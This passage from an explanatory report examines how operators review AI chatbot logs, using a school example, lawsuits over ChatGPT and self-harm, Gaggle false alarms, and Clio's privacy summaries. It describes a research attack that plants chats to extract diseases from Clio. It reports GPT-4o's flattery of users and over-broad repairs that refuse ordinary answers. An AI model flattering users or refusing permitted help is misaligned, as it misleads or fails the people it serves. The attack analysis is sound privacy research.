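The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 15 failures in common instead of 20, it would be 133, and with 25 it would be 80. Staff also have to agree on which findings are real failures before counting them, because a false alarm on only one list makes the estimated total too high.

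The method works only if the searches are independent, meaning that a failure's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. In practice, two searches often miss the same things. Suppose the log also contains 100 missed hints of distress that neither team recognises. Both lists stay the same, so the formula still gives a total of 100 and a share found of 70%. But the true total is 200, and the teams found 35% of it.

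Even a partial blind spot can cause problems. In the last row of the table, each team finds 60% of 100 easy failures and 10% of 100 hard ones.

| | True total | Found by either team | Estimated total | Apparent share found | True share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared blind spot | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70% | 70% |
| Neither team can see half the failures | 200 | 70 | 100 | 70% | 35% |
| Both teams find half the failures difficult | 200 | 103 | 132 | 78% | 52% |

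A review of a real system can miss a large share of its failures. Of the 24 incidents that Wu eventually labelled, 16 left no trace in the text that users saw, for example because a program had silently stopped. Having more people read that text would not have revealed them. Similarly, two teams who search the school's log will both miss all 20 of the failures that were never logged.

In the earlier test of the coffee chatbot, the two readers listed 15 and nine conversations, with eight in common. The formula gives a total of about 17, only one more than the 16 they found together. That estimate may be too low, because both readers had the same transcripts and were looking for the same kinds of defect, so anything that was hard to see in a transcript was probably hard for both of them to see.

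Searches that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same failures. Dubey found that a language model acting as a judge caught every case in which an agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which its information had become corrupted. The statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted cases. An operator would find more failures with both than with either alone. But the formula could then overestimate the total rather than underestimate it, because two searches that specialise in different failures have little overlap.

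For the school, the second search could be a month of reports from teachers, who hear about some failures that never reached the log. Suppose teachers report 20 failures and staff had already found five of them. The estimated total is 49 × 20 ÷ 5, or 196, close to the true 200. If staff had found only three of the 20, the estimate would be 327, and with seven it would be 140. Combining several months of reports would give a steadier estimate, as long as the chatbot and the tagger stayed the same. Even then, the estimate would leave out most of the failures that neither teachers nor reviewers are likely to notice.

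## What happens after a failure is found

The school's staff recognise about 49 failures a month. Some need an alert, but most need a repair. An alert may be too late if it takes a few hours, while a repair can still be worth making if it takes weeks.

### From flag to contact

If the 14-year-old writes at nine on a Thursday evening that she won't be here next term, four things have to happen before anyone speaks to her.

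| Step | Possible delay | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| The tagger flags the remark | Seconds | It misses the remark because the words are ordinary |
| Software or staff judge how urgent the flag is | Minutes to hours | They put it in the same queue as rude replies |
| A person reads the exchange and the earlier ones | Until someone is on duty | The reader opens only this exchange and assumes she is moving house |
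| The safeguarding lead talks to her or calls a parent | Until the school opens or the parent answers | The call goes to the wrong person, or frightens her |

If staff read flags only on Monday mornings, a user whose conversation is flagged for possible self-harm on Thursday evening waits three and a half days for a review. Staff also open only half the flags, so there is a 50% chance that nobody reads hers. Flags for possible self-harm therefore need a separate queue that someone reads in full, including at weekends.

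Suppose 120 of the month's 1,906 flags are for possible self-harm, and 12 of those concern a pupil who is in danger. If the school called a family after every flag, 108 of the 120 calls would be needless. A reader who recognises 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the others would confirm about 11 real cases and five false ones. If the school called only after a confirmed flag, about two-thirds of the calls would be justified instead of a tenth, but the reader would have dismissed about one pupil in danger.

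How sure staff need to be depends on what they plan to do. A response is worthwhile if the chance that the pupil is in danger is higher than this:

harm done by a needless response ÷ (harm done by a needless response + harm prevented by a justified one)

Suppose a quiet talk with a teacher does one unit of harm if it is needless and prevents 50 units if it is justified. The school should then arrange the talk whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. If a police visit does 25 units of harm when needless and prevents the same 50, the chance has to exceed 33%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the remark about next term could easily justify a talk without coming close to justifying a police visit. A call to a parent falls in between, and it may be the wrong choice if the pupil was hinting at trouble at home.

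Human confirmation is much harder for a large service to provide. ABC7's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) gives a figure of 1.2 million users a week. Spending ten minutes reading each user's conversations would take 200,000 hours a week, the work of 5,000 full-time employees. A company of that size has to use software to select which cases a person sees.

### The Raine lawsuit

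Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), his parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

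OpenAI disputes the family's account. The Star's *OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame in teen's death by suicide* (2025) reports that its lawyers told the court that ChatGPT did not cause the teen's death and had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also said he had told the chatbot that he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI also argued that he broke its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the teen had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act.

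In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint quotes selected parts of the chats without enough context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

The family's count of flags and OpenAI's count of referrals could both be correct. A crisis message goes to the user, who may ignore it, while an alert brings in someone else. If the family's figures are right, the tagger was not the main weakness, because even a 90% threshold would have produced 23 flags. Apparently, no step in the process sent flags to a person who could help. After the lawsuit, OpenAI introduced the parent alerts that the Youth AI Safety Institute later tested.

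The parents also allege that the last photograph he uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm. An alert that depended on that score would have failed at the most urgent moment. A rule that counted flags, such as ten in one week, would have triggered earlier without depending on any single score. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI acknowledged ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken during long interactions, which is another reason to look at the user's history. But a count can mislead too, since a pupil who spends two weeks on a Sylvia Plath project might also reach ten flags.

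LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a newer lawsuit, in which the family alleges that Mathias asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that OpenAI alerted neither his parents nor the authorities. An alert to his parents would have depended on whether they had linked their account to his.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

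In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned the suspect's ChatGPT account the previous June but hadn't told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government why OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer it to the police. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered both actions. OpenAI decided against a referral because it found no "credible and imminent planning". The detection and the ban worked as OpenAI intended, and the process stopped at the referral decision.

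Accounts of that decision conflict. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reported that staff had discussed contacting the police. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI, alleging that reviewers recommended a referral and the company's leadership declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Victims and their families make similar claims in 37 other lawsuits. Their lawyer says Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, repeatedly rejected requests to notify the authorities. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that Lehane was involved or that public relations influenced the decision, according to *Nạn nhân vụ xả súng ở Canada đệ đơn kiện OpenAI* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised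 for not alerting the police.

The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. O'Leary writes that OpenAI discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public, although the company has a system for detecting banned users who return. A ban can make a dangerous person harder to track, because the old account's history ends and the new one starts with no earlier flags.

OpenAI now consults mental-health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. It has also relaxed its criteria so that a user doesn't have to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI can refer the case. O'Leary promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds for flagging violence.

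She also writes that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company had begun refining those criteria with experts "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so this work may have started before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts already banned under the old criteria. An operator that lowers its threshold for alerts should also apply the new threshold to old cases, starting with the most serious.

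The shooting shows that OpenAI missed a dangerous person, but deciding where the threshold should be would require knowing how many other accounts looked equally alarming and how many of their users went on to hurt someone. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI published the total without saying how many referrals led to charges, which countries they went to, or how the figure compares with earlier quarters.

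OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots and links to news reports of two cases. In one, Brazilian police held a farmer for 54 days on suspicion of planning to kill his son and attack officers. He left custody on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The length of his custody and his release date imply that he was arrested around 20 June, so OpenAI probably made this referral before the quarter began.

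### False alarms in American schools

Many American schools use software that scans pupils' emails, documents and chats with classmates on school accounts and alerts staff to possible threats or self-harm. It doesn't cover conversations with a chatbot, but the alerts go through similar steps.

For *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), the Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas. In ten months, a program called Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. Gaggle's precision was therefore a little over a third, about six times that of the invented chatbot's tagger, but the district still received roughly 80 false alarms a month. Officials there also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

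*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a news investigation reposted by Value The Markets, reports on school monitoring in Vancouver, Washington. Nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of the district's enrolment, had a Gaggle alert in one year. One was a girl whose short story contained a mildly violent scene. A school counsellor defended such alerts because they let her meet pupils she didn't know. A false alarm affects a pupil very differently if it leads to an arrest rather than a friendly talk.

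In Tennessee in 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied in a school chat with a joke about killing Mexicans, which triggered an alert from Gaggle. Police arrested her that morning. According to her family, officers strip-searched her, she spent the night in a cell, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. State law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves little time to read the surrounding messages. Gaggle's chief executive said the school hadn't used the software as he intended, and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

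Alerts can also lead to pupils being hospitalised against their will. Police in Polk County, Florida, reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years and 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those pupils may have been in serious danger, but the figures don't show how many. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic.

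In Lawrence, the human check failed because staff couldn't see what had been flagged. Gaggle labelled a photography class's pictures as nudity and deleted them from the pupils' accounts, and the school called the pupils in to explain. EFF, an American digital-rights group, reports that even administrators couldn't see the images. Pupils who had kept copies were able to show the software was wrong. An operator that wants people to confirm its alerts has to let them see what triggered each one.

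### Repairing the school chatbot

To repair the chatbot, engineers first need to reproduce the failure. They send the logged conversation to the same model version 100 times, with the same system instructions, and the chatbot ignores the remark about next term in 83 replies. (These figures are invented, like the others for the school.) The failure is common enough in this conversation to be easy to study.

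To find the cause, reviewers remove one part of the input at a time. When they remove the instruction "only discuss schoolwork", the chatbot ignores the remark in only 15 of 100 replies, so this instruction causes most of the problem.

The engineers could change the instructions, the filter, the model or the surrounding code. A filter wouldn't help, because the reply contains nothing to block. Retraining the model would be slow, and the operator may depend on another company for it. The engineers therefore keep the instruction but add an exception telling the chatbot to respond first to any hint that a pupil is distressed or may disappear. The chatbot now ignores the remark in four of 100 replies.

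They then add the case to a test set run before every future change. The original wording isn't enough, so they write 40 variations and put some of them late in long conversations. The Raine family's complaint describes the risk of simpler tests, saying that GPT-4o got a perfect score for self-harm instructions on single-prompt tests.

The test set also needs harmless messages, such as one from a pupil who is moving to Leeds and another from a pupil who is writing about Juliet's death. With the new exception, the chatbot asks 12 of 40 such pupils whether they are safe. The engineers reword the exception to exclude fiction and ordinary moves. The chatbot then asks two of the 40, but it ignores the original remark in five of 100 replies instead of four.

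Next, staff search the old logs for the same pattern. The tagger misses 70% of omissions, so instead of relying on existing tags, they have a language model look for personal remarks that the chatbot ignored. The model returns 60 exchanges, and staff confirm that 14 are failures. Three of the pupils involved may still need help, and the safeguarding lead contacts them. If the operator deletes its logs after 30 days, the search can't find anyone who wrote before then.

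Finally, staff have to check whether the failure returns. Suppose it used to happen 20 times a month. The review finds only about 11% of omissions, so there is a 10% chance that staff would find none in a month even if the repair had done nothing. The fall from 83 to five ignored remarks in 100 reruns is much stronger evidence that the repair worked, but only for conversations like the one they tested. Staff should also rerun the tests when the model changes, because a new version may follow the instructions differently.

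### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

Finding a cause is much harder when several things change at once. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes.

| Change | Purpose | Began | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
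| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | Faster and cheaper resumption | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Limits on the length of replies | Less wordy answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after a break, but a bug made the software delete it again on every later turn. Claude therefore no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier decisions and became forgetful and repetitive.

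InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they used. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't easily distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Its own tests and its employees' use of the product didn't initially reproduce the problems.

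A fault that affects few sessions may barely change the overall failure rate. Suppose 5% of sessions normally fail, and a bug raises that to 20% for the one session in ten that a user resumes after a break. The overall rate rises only to 6.5%, but an operator that looks at resumed sessions separately will see their failure rate quadruple. To separate sessions this way, the operator needs logs that record more than the model version. Claude Code could get worse while running the same model because the changes were in the settings, instructions and surrounding software.

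The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it, and the staff needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce, so the case is better evidence for listening to complaints than for reading logs. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and felt the company had dismissed their complaints.

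To investigate the third change, engineers removed lines from the system instructions one at a time, as the school's engineers did, and ran a wider set of tests. After one test showed a 3% drop in performance, they withdrew the length limits. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to these instructions. It also plans to have more employees use the public version and to release risky changes gradually.

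### Withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI responded much faster to the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff saw from early use and user feedback that the model wasn't behaving as expected. They changed its system instructions that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

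VentureBeat (2025) reported that widespread user complaints preceded the withdrawal, so this problem also became obvious partly because people talked about it. It was easier to notice than the Claude Code faults, since one update reached users within two days and changed the tone of ordinary replies. Even a short delay exposed many people to it, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

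OpenAI restored the old version before it fully understood the cause. It initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model too agreeable. Restoring an earlier version is a useful first repair when a failure begins with an update, because it doesn't require a diagnosis. Doing so wouldn't have helped the school, whose instruction to discuss only schoolwork had been there from the start.

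OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, and it decided to add one. It also said it would block a release over bad behaviour even when numerical tests looked good. The new test should catch the same fault in future models, but a model that was too suspicious of its users could still pass it.

### Repairs that are too narrow or too broad

The easiest repair often fits only the case that staff found. If the school's engineers had told the chatbot to respond to the words "next term", it would have passed a test with the original message but failed to respond to a pupil who wrote "after the holidays". Wu's automated rules had the same weakness. Staff can check for it by having one person write the repair and another write test messages without seeing the repair.

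A repair can also be too broad and block useful answers. According to Thubron, OpenAI responded to the Raine lawsuit by preventing ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, and a month later it relaxed its restrictions on mental-health topics. A complete ban could prevent some dangerous replies, but it could also stop ChatGPT from answering a pupil who asks how to help a suicidal friend.

The safeguards that OpenAI announced in October 2026 could have a similar drawback. Rijo reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks. It will also give teenagers less practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. This may make it harder to plan an attack, but a pupil writing about a historical massacre may get a worse answer. OpenAI could measure how much worse the answers get by testing the new rules on ordinary history questions.

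Repairs can cause unrelated failures too. Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasons by default because users had complained that the product seemed to freeze, and it limited the length of replies because a new model was too wordy. Both changes addressed real problems but made the product worse at programming. The length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing.

The tagger may also need repairs. In Lawrence, officials adjusted Gaggle's settings to reduce false alerts. Such a change can make the software miss more real cases, and staff won't notice if they look only at the alerts that remain. Planted failures would show whether recall had fallen.

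### Measuring whether failures become rarer

Anthropic's account of Claude Code and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update are good evidence that the companies removed particular faults, but neither gives failure rates from before and after the repair, so we can't tell how much the total number of failures fell. User complaints also played a large part in both cases, so any improvement wouldn't be due to log review alone. Potts and Sudhof found far fewer failures in newer models than in old ones, but their comparison can't separate the effect of reviewing logs from the effects of other changes.

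For a before-and-after study to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in prevalence from 0.1% to 0.05%, at the usual 5% significance level, the school's staff would have to read about 47,000 random exchanges from each period. At 953 a month, each sample would take about four years.

Counting flags or complaints is an easier way to check whether a repair worked, but those counts can also fall for other reasons. If the operator raises the tagger's threshold in the month it repairs the chatbot, the tagger will flag less even if the repair did nothing. Users may also complain less because they've given up. An operator that wants to compare flags should run the same tagger, with the same threshold, on logs from before and after the repair.

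The school could also give a repair to a random half of its users and compare the two groups over the same month. This would rule out seasonal differences, such as the change in pupils' questions before exams. The school could reasonably test a correction to the system's history answers this way, but it shouldn't withhold a repair to how the system responds to messages about self-harm from half its pupils just to get a better comparison.

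OpenAI has promised a public report every six months on violence prevention and the effectiveness of its safeguards, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company hasn't listed the metrics it will publish. The number of referrals to the police alone couldn't show whether the safeguards work, because it could rise if OpenAI caught more dangerous users, if more people made threats, or if reviewers sent more false alarms.

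## How much privacy the review costs and how access can be limited

The school's staff read 953 exchanges in a month to find 49 failures. Of those exchanges, 899 contain no failure, so staff read about 18 sound exchanges for every failure they find. Most of these will be routine homework questions, but in some a pupil will have mentioned an illness or a row at home. If staff used the higher threshold and read all 432 flags, they would find about 65 failures and read five or six sound exchanges for each. A more precise tagger therefore protects pupils' privacy as well as saving staff time.

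A log can also harm people whose conversations no reviewer reads. Someone can steal it, a court can order the operator to hand it over, and the operator can find new uses for it. Users who know about the log may stop writing about the things they most need help with.

### Staff who read intimate conversations

In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) had a language model score 5,000 conversations with Claude for privacy. About 10% contained details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. If the school's exchanges were similar, about 90 of the 899 sound exchanges that staff read would contain such details. Identification is a greater concern at the school, where the reviewer may teach the pupil, than at a large company, where the reviewer is a stranger.

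The large companies let staff read some conversations and give users only partial control over this. The rules below come from Tom's Guide.

| Service | What people may read | What remains if the user opts out of training |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Selected conversations, to improve the models or check for abuse | Review for abuse, including of temporary chats |
| Gemini | Some conversations, which Google disconnects from the account before sending them to outside reviewers | Some review to protect users and Google's systems |
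| Microsoft Copilot | Some conversations, for product improvement and safety | Review of suspected breaches of the code of conduct |
| Claude | Conversations for model improvement, without identifying account details | Use of flagged conversations for safety |

Opting out of training is different from opting out of human review. Disconnecting a chat from its account does not change the text, so a reviewer can still read about a diagnosis or a dispute with a named employer.

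### Leaks

Deleting old exchanges limits how much a thief can take. If the school deletes exchanges after 30 days, its log holds about 180,000 at any time. Without deletion, it would hold about 2.2 million after a year, including some from pupils who had since left.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI argued similarly in its lawsuit with the New York Times, warning that having to keep logs for longer, especially deleted chats, would create new breach risks. OpenAI had an interest in saying so because it was trying to limit what it had to hand over, but the argument applies to any operator.

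### Demands from courts and police

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. Users' chats became evidence because some might contain copied articles. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

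The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended this duty from 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) describes an exception for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. If an American deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI had to keep it for a lawsuit unrelated to her, although she would have expected it to disappear within 30 days.

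The two sides also fought over how many chats the newspapers' lawyers could examine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, which gives only the company's side, says the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. By the time of The Decoder's report, the dispute concerned 120 million, and OpenAI was offering a sample of 20 million. It expected to need twelve weeks to prepare the sample. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) says the sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024, and left out business, education and API customers.

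OpenAI then asked to search the sample itself and hand over only what the search found. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused and ordered it to produce all 20 million chats, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). He held that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the chats' relevance, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

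OpenAI says it complied with the order for the 20 million chats, put them through a process to remove or mask private information, and restricted copying and printing. If a tenth of the chats contained identifying details, as in the Claude sample, and the masking missed one in 100 of those, 20,000 identifiable chats would remain. OpenAI also says Anthropic agreed to produce five million conversations in a separate case.

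Police can demand stored chats too, usually with a warrant or a court order. OpenAI's published total of referrals to the police covers cases the company reported on its own initiative, so it doesn't show how often the police demand chats.

### New uses and things left unsaid

Operators often find new uses for logs. OpenAI trains its models on consumer conversations unless the user opts out. In a pilot described by Anthropic (2026), three outside research groups each studied summaries of about 250,000 conversations with Claude. One group found that over half of its conversations involved consequential tasks, and that people were most likely to bring these when seeking professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. The researchers never saw the conversations, but the people in them had written to get advice rather than to take part in research. When such a study finds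 rule-breaking, Anthropic also passes the summaries to the team that enforces its rules.

If a school logs chatbot conversations for safeguarding, a teacher may later want to use the log to find out who had the chatbot write an essay. The operator can guard against this by listing the permitted uses before it starts recording and refusing any others.

Self-censorship is the hardest of these harms to measure, because a log can't contain what people decided not to write. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find a system like Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants, but they don't measure whether this happens. Suppose 20 pupils a month would hint at a crisis, and five of them stop after learning that staff may read their messages. The log would show a 25% fall in such hints, which staff could mistake for a fall in crises. Other pupils may start to hint at a crisis because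 they hope an adult will notice. The school would learn more about these effects from an anonymous survey than from the log.

### What each protection hides from reviewers

Suppose a pupil writes, "Mr Okafor shouts at me every week in orchestra. I can't tell Mum, she's on nights at St Mary's." Software could replace the names with "a teacher" and "a hospital". An outside contractor would be unlikely to identify anyone, but people at the school could still identify the teacher because they know who runs the orchestra. If the software wrote "a person" instead of "a teacher", the reviewer couldn't tell whether the pupil was complaining about an adult or a classmate.

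Software also leaves in details it should arguably remove. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) asked Claude Haiku 3 to summarise 100 invented medical chats and leave out personally identifiable information. The summaries still contained the person's age in 22 cases, gender in 53 and disease in 49. The instruction gave names and locations as examples of what to omit but didn't mention age or illness, so the model may have followed it as written.

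A pseudonymous code lets a reviewer follow one pupil over several weeks, but clues to the pupil's identity accumulate over that time. In a school of 1,000 pupils, suppose one in five is in the same year as this pupil, one in 20 plays the violin, and one in ten has recently moved house. If these facts are independent, only about one pupil fits all three (1,000 ÷ 5 ÷ 20 ÷ 10). The operator could assign new codes every month, but reviewers could not then follow a decline over a whole term.

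Keeping logs for only a short time limits what a thief or a court can get, but it also limits how far back reviewers can look for people harmed by a newly discovered failure.

An operator can also require staff to record a reason before they open an exchange. The software stores the reader's name, the time and the reason, and someone else checks a sample of these entries. This discourages browsing without hiding anything from a reviewer who has good grounds to look. But if a flag is the only acceptable reason, nobody can read the exchanges that the tagger missed. The rules therefore also have to allow random sampling, in which software selects a fixed number of exchanges.

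### How Clio summarises groups of conversations

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, lets analysts study conversations without reading them. It works in five steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to omit private information.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups those that are close together.
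3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again without private information.
5. Another check by a model removes any description that still contains private information.

Analysts see the descriptions, the size of each group and statistics such as the languages used. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

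To test accuracy, the Clio team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. It assigned 84% correctly in a similar set about harmful subjects. The team attributes some of this drop to the models' tendency to avoid writing about such subjects, which also made the test conversations worse.

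Human raters judged 96% of 200 summaries of real conversations accurate. The main weakness was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. This is a serious limitation for the school, because a summary of the 14-year-old's exchange might mention only a spelling check on a history paragraph. If the summary omitted her remark about next term, every later step would then lack it.

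In the privacy test, the share of texts with identifying details fell from about 10% in the raw conversations to 1.5% in the summaries and zero in the group descriptions. A model also did this scoring. It had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, in which the private details were fictional and had been added to the text.

These results apply to Clio's use in research. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Used this way, Clio helped expose a network of automated accounts that generated spam for search engines, although none of the conversations had broken the rules individually.

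Clio can also reveal a tagger's weaknesses. Tamkin and colleagues looked for groups of conversations that a model rated as more or less worrying than Anthropic's safety classifiers did. The classifiers wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

But analysts who can't read the conversations can't easily check the descriptions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when there is none. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's bad wording had produced misleading descriptions. Researchers can reduce this risk by allowing "nothing notable" as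 an answer.

### An attack on Clio

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could extract private information from Clio's descriptions by planting chats among the ones it analyses. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using real public chats mixed with invented medical ones. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the target's disease.

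The best version of the attack found the disease for 39% of targets, with Claude models running the copy and 1,000 public chats in the sample. A model that guessed from the known facts alone was right for 22%. A more cautious version of the attack, which answered only when a description clearly revealed the disease, answered for 17% of targets and was right every time.

The attack became much less effective in larger samples, even when the attacker knew five symptoms.

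| Public chats in the sample | Targets whose disease the cautious attack revealed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

The last row represents only two of the 100 people targeted, but a privacy protection has to work for them too.

Across four families of models, the cautious attack extracted a disease from 163 descriptions, and Clio's final privacy check rated all of them acceptable. More than half got the best possible score, partly because they contained no names. The check had done well on Anthropic's own test, but that test used planted examples, which again didn't represent the failures that mattered.

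Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned whether anyone could carry out the attack in practice. It argues that an attacker wouldn't know when to plant the chats, which would then have to be selected in random sampling and pass human review. For its research pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the descriptions. They identified no one, although they linked one group to a popular open-source program.

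Random sampling is a strong obstacle to this attack. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker who needed 49 planted chats in the sample would have to write about 49,000. The target's own chat would also have only a one in 1,000 chance of being selected, whereas Annamalai and colleagues always included it. They reply that outside researchers, or people those researchers know, could learn a study's design in advance and plant chats. Anthropic considered planted chats and dishonest researchers separately but not together. The danger to most users seems small, mainly because of the sampling, since the automated check offers little protection against this attack.

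### Mathematical guarantees

A newer system called Urania produces similar summaries with a mathematical guarantee known as differential privacy. It adds random noise, so that no single conversation can change the output by much. For any possible set of outputs:

chance with the conversation included ≤ e^ε × chance without it + δ

Here *e* is about 2.718, ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1, including a conversation makes an output at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

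Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania with ε set to 25. That setting permits a factor of about 72 billion, so it guarantees almost no privacy. But with Claude models, only 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description.

The same noise makes the summaries less useful. Annamalai and colleagues report that Urania's developers found it covered topics substantially less well, even with weak privacy settings. The guarantee also applies to one conversation at a time, so it gives weaker protection to a person who has had many conversations.

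### Why group summaries miss a single dangerous exchange

Group summaries work well when many people do the same thing. If thousands of pupils get wrong dates from the chatbot, the school can learn about the problem without opening anyone's conversation.

But the features that protect privacy also hide a single dangerous exchange. Suppose Clio's minimum group size is 50, the figure used in the attack experiments. The chatbot ignores a remark like the one about next term 20 times a month, so Clio would discard the group even if it put all 20 together. If it placed them among thousands of spelling checks instead, the description would be about spelling. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is "not useful" for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

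Better models could write more complete summaries, but they wouldn't remove this conflict. Under a strong differential privacy guarantee, the output must be nearly the same whether or not the pupil wrote her message, so staff can't use it to find her. After the Imperial College audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per group in future studies. This should make people harder to identify, but it will also hide more of the uncommon patterns.

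The school therefore needs both methods. It can use group summaries to look for common faults and for subjects its tagger handles badly. To find a pupil in danger, software must examine each conversation separately, and a person must be able to open the ones it flags.

### Three faults that engineers couldn't see

Privacy controls can also slow the repair of common faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three technical faults that made Claude's answers worse.

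| Fault | Began | Effect | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers | 4 September |
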